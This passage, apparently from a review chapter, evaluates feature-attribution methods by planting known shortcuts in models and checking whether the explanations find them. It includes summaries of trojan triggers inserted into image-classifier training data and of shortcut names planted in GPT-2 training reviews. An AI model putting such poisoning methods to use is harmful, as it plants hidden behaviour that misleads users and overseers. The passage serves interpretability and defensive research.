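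This defence does not cover LIME, which gives one score to each patch of similar colour. A stripe of random pixels or a gradual dimming may not follow the edges of those patches. *AttributionLab* tested LIME with three segmentation algorithms on a network whose workings its designers had set by hand. LIME reached an F1 score of 0.6 with a modern segmentation model, but not with the default algorithm, which Zhou and colleagues used. Their results therefore apply to LIME's default settings, and LIME might do better with better segments.

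#### Signals that consist of something missing

The methods often found a watermark when one was present but did worse on images without one, even though its absence was the only good reason to predict "negative". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and otherwise predict "negative" by default. They add that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily create one.

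Suppose a model outputs 1 if a watermark is present and 0 otherwise. When LIME hides patches of an image without a watermark, the output stays at 0, so every patch scores zero. If the image has a watermark, the output falls to 0 whenever LIME hides it, so the patch that contains the watermark gets a high score.

Exact marginal SHAP does not have this problem if it treats the whole rectangle as one feature. It fills in the rectangle from other images, half of which have a watermark, so the average output is 0.5. The rectangle then scores 0.5 in an image with a watermark and −0.5 in one without. An attribution can therefore show that something is missing if the method compares the image with others that contain it. GradientSHAP also compared the image with others, but it did so pixel by pixel, and the watermarks were in different positions.

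#### Accuracy and visibility

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the attribution share at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, a model must rely on the planted change for more and more images, so the share should rise too. The rise was clearest for SHAP on watermarks. For the other methods and changes, it was slight or irregular. An engineer watching these attribution maps during training would usually have had no warning that the model was coming to depend on an artefact.

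In another 100 runs, they varied how visible the changes were but kept the region the same. For example, the height of the watermark text ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. Again, only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, with higher shares for larger text. This is the opposite of what an inspector needs, because an inspector can see large text without help and needs the map most when the text is small.

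Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone relies on an attribution method. Developers would train models that have to use a known feature, apply the method to them, and check whether it highlights that feature. The results depend heavily on the kind of change, so a dry run with a watermark gives little evidence of whether the method would find, for instance, a difference in brightness between two scanners.

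### When the birds still predict the label

If r is above 0.5, the birds themselves carry some information about the new label, and it is no longer obvious what share the planted change should receive. Zhou and colleagues derived a minimum from Shapley values. They treated the image as two features, the joint effective region M and everything else, O. The payoff is accuracy. Write a(M) for the accuracy attainable with M alone, a(M, O) for the accuracy with both, and so on. The value of M is then

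v(M) = ½ [ a(M) − a(∅) ] + ½ [ a(M, O) − a(O) ].

Without any information, accuracy is 0.5. For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M, O) are both 1, and a(O) is at most r because of label reassignment. So v(M) is at least ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − r). The two values together add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing by this total gives

share of M ≥ 1.5 − r.

The minimum is 100% at r = 0.5, 80% at r = 0.7 and 50% at r = 1. The study compared this minimum with the maps from 120 models, all over 95% accurate, at six values of r. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as r rose. The gradient also roughly followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. For the other changes, no method showed the pattern, and whether the two species looked alike made no clear difference.

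These results are weaker evidence against the methods than the results at r = 0.5. If r is below 1, the same photograph can occur with either label, so a perfect model has to follow the planted change every time. Its predictions do not depend on the bird, and a share of 100% would be correct at r = 0.9 as well as at r = 0.5. The formula allows a share of 100% but does not require it, because it credits the birds with the information they carry about the label in the data, much as conditional SHAP does. So there is no reason to expect the share to fall as r rises.

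At r = 1 the minimum itself can be wrong. The bird and the watermark are then each enough to determine the label, so a model may identify the bird and ignore the watermark. The correct share for the watermark would be 0%, but the formula sets it to at least 50%. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their definition gives M full accuracy even in such cases, and left open whether this is reasonable.

### Articles in beer reviews

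Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Only the articles now predicted the label, so a model with high accuracy had to use them.

The first attributions tested were attention weights. The model reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so equal weights would have given them almost as much. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The weights on articles either did not stand out or stood out only from those on neighbouring words.

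The model's design helps explain this result. Before applying attention, the network turns each word into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. The numbers for "beer" in "the beer" can therefore encode that "the" came first. A high attention weight on "beer" may then pass on information about "the", and someone who reads the weights as word scores will wrongly credit "beer" for it.

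Rationale models did much better. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions, one with reinforcement learning, as Lei and colleagues did, and one with a smoother form of selection that allows ordinary gradient training. Each had to select a fixed proportion of the words, between 7% and 15%. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so a model that selects 15% can have a precision of at most 53%, and one that selects 7% can have a recall of at most 89%. Almost all the models came close to these limits. The exception was the smoother version at the lowest selection rate, which tended to select the first few words of each review, some of which were articles.

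Rationale models succeed partly because their second part receives only the words the first part selects, so it could not normally predict the label if the first part selected no articles. The first part could in principle encode the label in its choice of words, but Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this. A model that selects the decisive words may also select others that merely look like them. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately, with articles that had no relation to the label.

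### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a different way to make sure that a model relies on a planted feature. They trained image classifiers to respond to hidden triggers, known as trojans. They inserted a small picture, such as a smiley, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images to a chosen class. They could then measure directly how often the trigger changed the model's prediction. The smiley made the network classify images of any kind as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time, and the other three triggers of this type worked between 92% and 98% of the time.

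They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with triggers and calculated the correlation between each map and the true position of the trigger. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in an image and does not use the network. Only occlusion, one of the oldest methods, consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, LIME and an estimate of Shapley values from random samples, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

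Correlation is a strict measure. A trigger covered 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 8%. A map that perfectly highlighted one quarter of the trigger and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.48, although a person would find the trigger immediately. Low correlations therefore do not prove that the maps were useless. It is harder to explain why the maps scored lower than an edge detector, which was judged by the same measure and does not use the model. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

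Occlusion may not do as well on other shortcuts. Casper and colleagues note that it has difficulty with very small and very large features and with sets of features. Like LIME, it would also miss a model's use of the absence of a watermark, because covering a patch does not create one.

### Planted signals in language models

Researchers have since planted shortcuts in language models. An early example, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), introduced a procedure for text classifiers that involves planting certain words as shortcuts, checking that the trained model uses them, and testing whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. Method settings that others had dismissed as inferior sometimes revealed the shortcuts better. As with images, whether a method could be recommended depended on its configuration and the kind of shortcut.

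Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, wanted a less extreme case, in which the model relies on the shortcut only part of the time. They inserted the names of actors into film reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but had a large effect:

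| Reviews | Original name | Name linked to the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% correct | 54% correct |
| Negative | 70% correct | 33% correct |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

To test the attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the negative actor's name or a random name. A good method should give the negative actor's name a higher score. This is a fairer test than requiring the name to get nearly all the attribution, since the model also uses the rest of the review. They used two measures of how well the scores separated the two kinds of name. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which follows information through certain parts of the network, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on the other, which takes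 into account how far apart the scores are. It was also much faster, with one run of the model per review compared with 3,000 for LIME.

Their method had an advantage because they designed it after studying how this model processes these shortcuts. They warn that it could mislead in other cases. For example, if the model gathers the meaning of a sentence at the full stop, the method might highlight the full stop.

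*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) also tests attributions, but on features inside GPT-2 instead of words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates numbers from the middle of GPT-2 into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

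They then edited sentences in ways whose effect they knew, either adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only emotional word. For each edit, they checked whether the attribution scores ranked the internal features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. They measured this by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the pneumonia study (0.5 is guessing).

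| Scores | Added clause | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the probe | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP found additions fairly well and deletions hardly at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect.

The SHAP formula for linear models suggests a simpler reason. A feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If deleting a word switches a feature off, the feature's value becomes zero, so it gets the same score as in a sentence that never contained the word. Comparing against the original sentence instead of the average would reveal the change, but an inspector who has only the edited sentence cannot do this. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly avoided it because it would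 build the answer into the scores.

For additions, the averaged scores did exactly as well as the scores for the edited sentence, even though the averaged scores are the same for every sentence and so contain no information about what someone added to a particular one. Much of the success may therefore come from emotional clauses tending to activate features that are important in general. The individual scores did slightly better in another comparison. For additions, their correlation with the effect of switching each feature off in GPT-2 was 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the averaged scores.

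The right answer is less certain in this test than in label reassignment, because a feature that changes after an edit may not be one that GPT-2 uses to judge the sentence. As a check, the experimenters measured how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, before and after each edit. The preference moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of additions.

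The paper also warns against relying on agreement between methods as evidence that they are right, because similar methods can make the same mistake. For a probe with a hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's ranking correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the effect when each feature was changed in GPT-2, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

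Both GPT-2 studies treat the model as a classifier that reads a fixed text and chooses between two answers. But a chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no fixed set of features to score, and that researchers need to specify what an attribution should explain before they can test it. For example, to test a method by planting a feature in a chatbot's training data, they would have to decide whether the method should trace the last word of an answer to the user's question or to the words just before it.

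## Whether attributions stay off features that carry no information

When every article in a beer review matched the label, rationale models found nearly all the articles they could. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by adding articles that look the same but are unrelated to the label.

### Decisive and random articles in the same review

They cut each review at its midpoint and gave it a random label. In the first half, they changed all the articles to "the" or "a" depending on the label. In the second half, they changed all the articles to one of these two words, chosen at random. A model can get every label right from the articles in the first half, while those in the second half carry no information about the label. Another version of the data swaps the roles of the two halves.

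All the models were more than 97% accurate. The bound derived earlier shows that picking the random articles again could change at most 6% of their predictions, so a good attribution should give them very little weight. The table shows the average attention shares over 11 training runs, with standard deviations.

| Position of the decisive articles | Words | Fraction of all words | Attention share |
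|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Decisive articles | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7% |
| First half | Random articles | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0% |
| Second half | Decisive articles | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4% |
| Second half | Random articles | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3% |

When the decisive articles were in the first half, attention fell almost entirely on them in the first run, but ten more runs did not repeat this result. Someone who had trained only the first model might have concluded that attention weights are reliable. One run at about 93% and ten at about 8% would produce the average and spread in the first row.

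When the decisive articles were in the second half, decisive and random articles both received about three times the attention that equal weights would give them. The weights were higher for articles than for other words, but they didn't separate decisive articles from random ones. As in the earlier test, a word with a high weight may pass on information about another word, here a decisive article elsewhere in the review.

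The rationale models had to select between 3% and 9% of the words, and they selected almost only articles. However, they sometimes missed decisive articles and selected random ones, especially the version trained with reinforcement learning, whose precision was well below the best possible. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the reinforcement-learning algorithm is known to be difficult to train with. They consider a random article more misleading than other irrelevant words because it looks like a plausible reason for the prediction.

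The task may also contribute. All the decisive articles in a review are the same word, so one is enough to reveal the label. Once the model has selected one, filling the rest of the rationale with random articles does not reduce accuracy, and training penalises only rationales of the wrong length. Training therefore does little to keep uninformative words out of the rationale, even when the model is accurate.

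### Dogs that make no difference

For images, Yang and Kim had already looked for false positives in 2019. One test added a dog-shaped patch to a photograph of a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. In one example, the patch moved the output vector by a distance of 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. For most methods, the region's average attribution score was much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were GradCAM and the plain gradient.

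Yang and Kim count these higher scores as errors, but a patch can leave the output unchanged because the effects of its pixels cancel. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂. Raising both features by 1 doesn't change the output, but the model uses both, and SHAP correctly raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so opposing effects could not cancel in their averages. The maps may therefore have scored the pixels correctly, but they would still mislead a user who concluded that the dog as a whole mattered to the prediction.

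Yang and Kim also questioned the common practice of multiplying a gradient by the pixel's value, which integrated gradients does when its baseline is black. They suspected that this highlights whatever is visible in the image.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known earlier study, the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a watermark is highlighted because the network has learned to use it or only because it stands out.

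They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and prepared three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark near the top of the image appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

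The networks did learn different things. The table shows their AUROC on new images, multiplied by 100, so that 50 is guessing.

| Training data | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermark | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

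The networks trained with an informative watermark did best while the watermark remained informative and lost 13 points when it no longer was. Relying on the watermark is the kind of shortcut an inspector wants to find. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark did about equally well on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to all the networks. Two of these, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, appeared earlier. Deconvolution sends a class score backwards through the network and keeps only the positive signals. The other two, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, are variants of LRP, which also works backwards and divides the score among the inputs of each layer.

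As a control, they ran an edge detector, as Casper and colleagues had done in their test of hidden triggers.

They measured the average score of a pixel in the watermark divided by the average score of a pixel in the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark gets no special attention. The watermark covered about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to an attribution share of about 24%. These are the average ratios for images with a watermark:

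| Method | Trained with informative watermark | Trained with uninformative watermark | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When the image had no watermark, the five methods' ratios were between about 1.0 and 1.2. Whether the watermark was visible explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

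The second figure is so small partly because the calculation pools images with and without a watermark. For these two kinds of network, visibility accounts for 61% to 70% of the variation, and informativeness explains only about 5% to 10% of the rest. An inspector who sees a highlighted watermark, with a ratio of 1.8 or 1.7, has almost no way of telling whether the network relies on it.

The methods also did badly on images without the watermark. For a network trained with the informative watermark, the watermark is evidence for "dog" and an empty spot at the top of the image is evidence for "cat". Yet the ratios for images without the watermark were close to 1, much as in the other networks. Zhou and colleagues had found the same weakness with their bird photographs.

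### Whether the networks ignored the uninformative watermark

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mostly on how conspicuous something is in the test image rather than on what the network has learned. This would follow if the networks in the second and third groups ignored the watermark, but they may not have ignored it.

The networks trained without watermarks still responded to them. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the images had one, and to 84.7 when most of the dogs did. An unfamiliar watermark that pushed predictions towards "cat" would explain the second drop. If the watermark changed the outputs, an attribution that explains those outputs should highlight it. The high ratios for these networks may therefore be partly justified, even though the networks never learned to use the watermark.

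The networks trained with the uninformative watermark are a harder case. Their steady AUROC suggests that the watermark did not push their predictions consistently towards either animal. But the watermark is translucent, and the pixels under it still show part of the photograph. From the way Clark and colleagues combined the two images, a pixel of brightness x becomes

1 − w + wx,

where 0 is black, 1 is white, and w is between 0.2 and 0.4 inside the logo and text. With w = 0.3, a range from 0 to 1 shrinks to a range from 0.7 to 1. A network that wants to use an ear under the watermark has to correct for this, and to do so it has to detect that the watermark is there. The watermark would then be a suppressor, and the network would be using it to see the animal better.

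Clark and colleagues argue that if suppression explained the scores, networks trained with the uninformative watermark should have higher ratios than networks trained without one, but their ratios were lower. This is good evidence that suppression is not the main reason for high scores in general. It does not show that the networks trained with the uninformative watermark ignored it, since the networks trained without one may have high ratios because the watermark disturbed them.

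Comparing the outputs for the two copies of each test image would help settle the question. If the outputs barely differ but the watermark still gets a high score, suppression can't be ruled out entirely, since a perfect correction would also leave the output unchanged. One could then alter the watermark slightly, for example by changing its opacity but not the pixels around it. The output should change if the network corrects for the watermark, but not if it ignores it.

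The ratio also measures the scores of pixels, but it is the watermark's presence that carries no information. The pixels under the watermark may show an ear or an eye, so some of them are informative. The networks were also far from perfect. If the scores of cats and dogs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%. At that accuracy, the bound derived earlier would allow up to 38% of the predictions to change with the watermark, so we can conclude little about such a network from the decline requirement.

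These objections weaken the claim that the scores are largely independent of the network, but the inspector still can't tell a network that uses the watermark as a shortcut from one that uses it to correct the image or is merely disturbed by it.

Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, and their results may not apply to it. LIME gives an edge a score of zero, apart from noise, if hiding the edge has no effect on the output. Clark and colleagues also tested only one network design and used the methods' default settings.

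### Scores that follow brightness

To find out why these methods highlight the watermark, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the colour coding reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. Reversing the coding doesn't change the information in a picture, and the networks' AUROC barely changed, but the attribution scores changed considerably. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area a lower ratio when the watermark was present than when it was absent. So did integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks.

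The formula for integrated gradients explains most of this. With a baseline of zero, the score is the pixel's value times an average gradient. A mid-grey pixel has a value of 0.5 in either code. The watermark with w = 0.3 raises that value to 0.85 in the normal code and lowers it to 0.15 in the reversed one, whatever the network has learned. In effect, the method compares the image with an all-black picture in the normal code and an all-white picture in the reversed one. This supports Yang and Kim's suspicion about multiplying by the pixel's value.

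Like the edge detector, Deconvolution and LRP-αβ gave the watermark a higher ratio in both codes, so their scores seem to depend more on edges than on brightness.

Clark and colleagues also ran a test in which the clue was the brightness of the whole picture. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, described by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In one version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, so that brightness gave no information. In the third, they did not change the brightness.

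The networks trained with the informative change relied on it heavily. Their AUROC was 96.8 on similar data, but only 64.3 when brightness no longer indicated the class. The other two kinds of network stayed between 87.5 and 89.8 on all the test data.

The researchers measured how much of the attribution for these photographs went to the lightness values. In all three kinds of network, this share rose for brightened pictures and fell for darkened ones with every method except deconvolution. The fall is clearly misleading for the networks with the shortcut. In their training data, darkened pictures always showed an animal and brightened ones always showed a vehicle, so lightness was equally useful in both cases.

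Deconvolution gave lightness a higher share for both darkened and brightened pictures in the networks with the shortcut and showed no noticeable difference in the others, as it should. But it had not distinguished the informative watermark from the uninformative one, so its success with lightness is no reason to trust it with other artefacts.

### Memorised noise

The decline requirement depends on how one measures a model's performance. A model can be 100% accurate on its training data while relying entirely on noise.

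A decision tree shows how this happens. At each step, the training algorithm looks for the split that best separates the training labels. Even if the labels were coin tosses, some split would separate them slightly by luck, and the algorithm would use it. The algorithm can keep splitting until every leaf, the group of cases at the end of a branch, contains only one label. The tree then gets every training case right but does no better than chance on new ones.

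The bound on changed predictions also fails here, because its derivation assumes that the model is as likely to be right about an X-ray with a redrawn border as about the original X-ray. This is false if the model has memorised the original.

Features with many values are the most likely to cause trouble. A yes/no feature offers only one possible split, but a feature with 50 values offers 49, and the best of 49 useless splits often looks good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, analysed how much credit such features get from a standard measure called mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which adds up how much each feature's splits helped to separate the training labels. For n training cases, p features and a tree of depth d whose leaves each hold at least m cases, the expected total for all the noise features is at most

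C × d × log(np) / m,

where C is a constant. This result assumes that the noise features are independent of the useful ones. Deep trees with small leaves are therefore the worst, and in one of their simulations the credit for noise dropped sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

MDI judges splits on the same cases used to choose them, so a feature gets credit even for splits that work only by chance. SHAP doesn't use the labels, but it explains the tree's output, which the useless splits also affect. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, illustrates this with Titanic passenger data. He trained a random forest, which averages many trees, to predict survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID number. For one passenger, the ID number had the second-largest SHAP score, ahead of ticket class. When Loecher scrambled the ID numbers, the spread of their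 SHAP scores barely changed, so the forest was evidently fitting noise.

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that permutation importance on held-out cases did not rate the ID number as important in the same kind of data. This fits the distinction between explaining predictions and explaining accuracy, because the ID number affects the forest's predictions but does not help it predict the survival of passengers outside its training data.

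### Correcting the scores

Loecher's correction uses the fact that noise differs from one sample to the next:

1. Split the data into two parts, A and B, and train a separate forest on each.
2. For every case in B, compute the SHAP scores from forest B, which has seen the case, and from forest A, which has not.
3. For each feature, find the slope β that best predicts the scores from forest A as β times the scores from forest B.
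4. Multiply the feature's scores from forest B by β.

β is close to 1 for an informative feature, because both forests learn roughly the same relationship, and close to 0 for a noise feature, because they learn unrelated patterns. In a simulation with one informative feature out of five, one forest's scores explained 91% of the variation in the other forest's scores for the informative feature, and at most 5% for each of the other four.

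Another version uses a single forest and takes less computation. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a random sample of the data and leaves out about a third of the cases, called its out-of-bag cases. One can therefore compare the SHAP scores for the cases each tree trained on with those for its out-of-bag cases.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, try to identify noise without new data or a second forest. They ask how far each SHAP score could move if a few extra cases with unknown labels landed in the leaves of the trees. If a leaf holds N training cases and n of them are positive, its output is n/N. With m extra cases, the output could be anywhere from

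n / (N + m) to (n + m) / (N + m).

For a leaf with four positive cases out of five, two extra cases turn an output of 0.80 into a range of 0.57 to 0.86. For a leaf with 80 out of 100, the range is only 0.78 to 0.80. Features whose scores come from small leaves therefore tend to get wide intervals. A feature's cautious score is the smallest absolute value in its interval, averaged over the test cases.

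Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 2,000 observations and 50 features, of which only five, chosen from the first ten, affected the label. The first feature had two possible values, the second three, and so on up to 51, so the features with the most values were all noise. Loecher had run nearly the same simulation, based on an earlier one by Li and colleagues. The table shows the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scores higher than a randomly chosen noise feature.

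| Score | Zhu and colleagues | Loecher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| SHAP with the sample-splitting correction | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SHAP from out-of-bag cases only | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Smallest value in the interval | 0.83 | not tested |
| Largest value in the interval | 0.81 | not tested |

The sample-splitting correction was the best method in Loecher's simulation and the worst in the more recent one. Leaf size is one likely reason. Loecher grew his trees until leaves could hold a single case. Zhu and colleagues required at least 5, 10 or 20 cases per leaf in their main experiments, and if they did the same here, their forests fitted less noise and left less for the correction to remove. In Li and colleagues' version with 1,000 observations, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 increased SHAP's AUC from 0.55 to 0.68.

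Chance may also have affected these results. Loecher averaged 100 repetitions, but Zhu and colleagues averaged only five. With five informative features in each repetition, a rough calculation gives each of their averages a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing methods on the same data is somewhat more precise, but an improvement from 0.82 to 0.83 is still very weak evidence that the cautious score removes noise. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the score does not test whether an attribution would hold for unseen cases.

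The simulation is also far from meeting the conditions of the decline requirement. The probability of a positive label lies between 27% and 73% for every observation. If all values of each feature are equally common, even a model that knew the true probabilities would be right only about 56% of the time. The AUC measures only how the scores are ordered, not what share of the attribution goes to the noise features.

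The sample-splitting correction brings the scores closer to what the data support, but it also hides how much the forest relies on noise features. After correcting the scores, Loecher rescales them all by the same factor so that they add up to the prediction again. Suppose an informative feature has a score of 0.20 and a noise feature 0.10, and their slopes are 0.9 and 0.05. The corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.005, which become about 0.29 and 0.01 after rescaling. The noise feature's score is now close to zero, even though the feature accounted for a third of this prediction's distance from the average.

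Loecher accepts this, and writes that the "bias" is a true effect for someone who wants to understand the forest itself, and an error only for someone who wants to learn which features matter in the world. An engineer checking the Titanic forest should want to see the high score for the ID number, because it shows that the forest has overfitted. The remedy is to train a better forest, for example with larger leaves, and confirm on held-out passengers that it has improved.

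## When an accurate model needs a feature that says nothing about the label

A feature that is independent of the label can make a model more accurate, and then the two requirements conflict. Zhou and colleagues expect "any reliance" on such features to harm performance. This holds for Loecher's Titanic forest, which used the passenger ID number to fit noise, so a better forest would rely on it less.

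### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a medical sensor picks up a signal s, which is 1 in patients with a disease and −1 in the others, with equally many of each. It also picks up electrical noise d, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A second sensor picks up only the noise. The model receives the two readings

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

and has to predict s. The second reading is independent of the label, so it belongs to F_N, and a model that had only this reading could do no better than guess. Yet x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so x₂ is a suppressor: it lets the model remove the noise from x₁.

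Consider models that subtract a fraction k of the second reading and predict the disease if the result is positive. They compute

x₁ − kx₂ = s + (1 − k)d,

so they are right with probability Φ(1 / (2(1 − k))), where Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The table also gives the attribution share of x₂ when the scores are gradients, and the accuracy after someone shuffles x₂ among the patients.

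| Fraction of x₂ subtracted | Accuracy | Gradient share of x₂ | Accuracy after shuffling x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0% | 69% |
| Half | 84% | 33% | 67% |
| Three quarters | 98% | 43% | 66% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 64% |

The more accurate the model, the more it relies on x₂. Shuffling x₂ changes 36% of the perfect model's predictions. The bound derived earlier, which would allow no changes, does not apply here because x₂ is related to x₁.

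An explanation of the perfect model must give x₂ a nonzero score to cover the features the model uses, but it must give x₂ a score of zero for the share of F_N to fall to zero. Methods that explain accuracy, to which Zhou and colleagues primarily apply the second requirement, face the same conflict. Permutation importance gives the random white border an expected score of zero, but it gives x₂ a score of 36 percentage points because x₂ contributes that much to the accuracy.

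The conflict can be missed if only the attribution shares are checked. A map that assigns its whole score to x₁ has an Attr%(F_C) of 100% and an Attr%(F_N) of 0%, which satisfies both formulas, but it highlights only one of the two features the model uses.

A suppressor can also get the highest score. If the second sensor recorded only d/3, the perfect model would have to compute x₁ − 3x₂, and the gradient would give the suppressor a share of 75%.

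Suppressors are probably common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for that age, even though age alone carries no information about the disease. In photographs, lighting and weather can also be suppressors.

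### Exclusive-or

The second case is exclusive-or, the rule from the earlier example in which the label indicates whether two coin flips differ. Each flip alone is independent of the label, so both belong to F_N. A perfect model must use both, so both also belong to F_C. Because the two sets are identical, Attr%(F_C) and Attr%(F_N) are equal. This time the formulas themselves conflict, since they require the first to be close to 1 and the second close to 0.

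In the sensor example, x₁ is informative by itself and x₂ only improves the prediction. In exclusive-or, no single feature is informative by itself, so removing every feature that is independent of the label removes everything the model needs.

Milder versions of this occur in ordinary data. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, examined a model that predicts house prices. Longitude and latitude were of limited use alone but highly predictive in combination with the other features, because together they determine the exact location.

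### A stricter definition of "non-informative"

Both conflicts disappear if every feature in F_N is independent of the label and all other features jointly, which is the condition used for the accuracy bound. In the sensor example, x₂ doesn't meet this condition because it has a correlation of 0.89 with x₁. Neither coin flip meets it, because each flip determines the label once the other is known. A model with the lowest attainable logarithmic loss ignores any feature that meets the condition, as it does the white border, so that feature's score should be zero under both requirements.

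Requiring only that a feature be independent of the label given the other features would not be enough. Each of the two identical copies in the earlier example meets that condition, but a perfect model may use both, and a correct explanation then gives each a score.

The stricter condition excludes some of the features that Zhou and colleagues treat as uninformative. The white border meets the condition if it is added to randomly chosen images, in a margin that is otherwise always blank. The border has to count as a single feature, because each of its pixels reveals the colour of the others. If the border covers part of the X-ray, its presence still meets the condition, but the pixels along the edge don't, because they sometimes show anatomy.

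The random articles in half of each beer review pass the test as a group, because one random choice per review determines all of them and that choice is unrelated to the label and to every other word.

The bird photographs are a less clear-cut case. The changes planted in them were designed to be informative, so the uninformative features are the pixels outside the changed region. These pixels fail the joint condition because they resemble the pixels inside the region. They are suppressors when they help a model recognise the change, as in the earlier example of the dimmed centre.

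Very few natural features meet the repaired requirement's condition, because almost every pixel is related to its neighbours and almost every medical measurement to some other measurement. The requirement is therefore useful mainly for tests with planted features. It does not apply to a suppressor in real data, so it leaves open whether an explanation should give the suppressor a score.

### The statistical association property

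Haufe, Wilming and several co-authors answer that it should not. They hold that a feature can be important only if it is associated with the label, and call this the statistical association property:

if feature j receives a non-zero score, then Xⱼ is not independent of Y.

The rule works in one direction only. An informative feature may still score zero, for example because the model does not use it.

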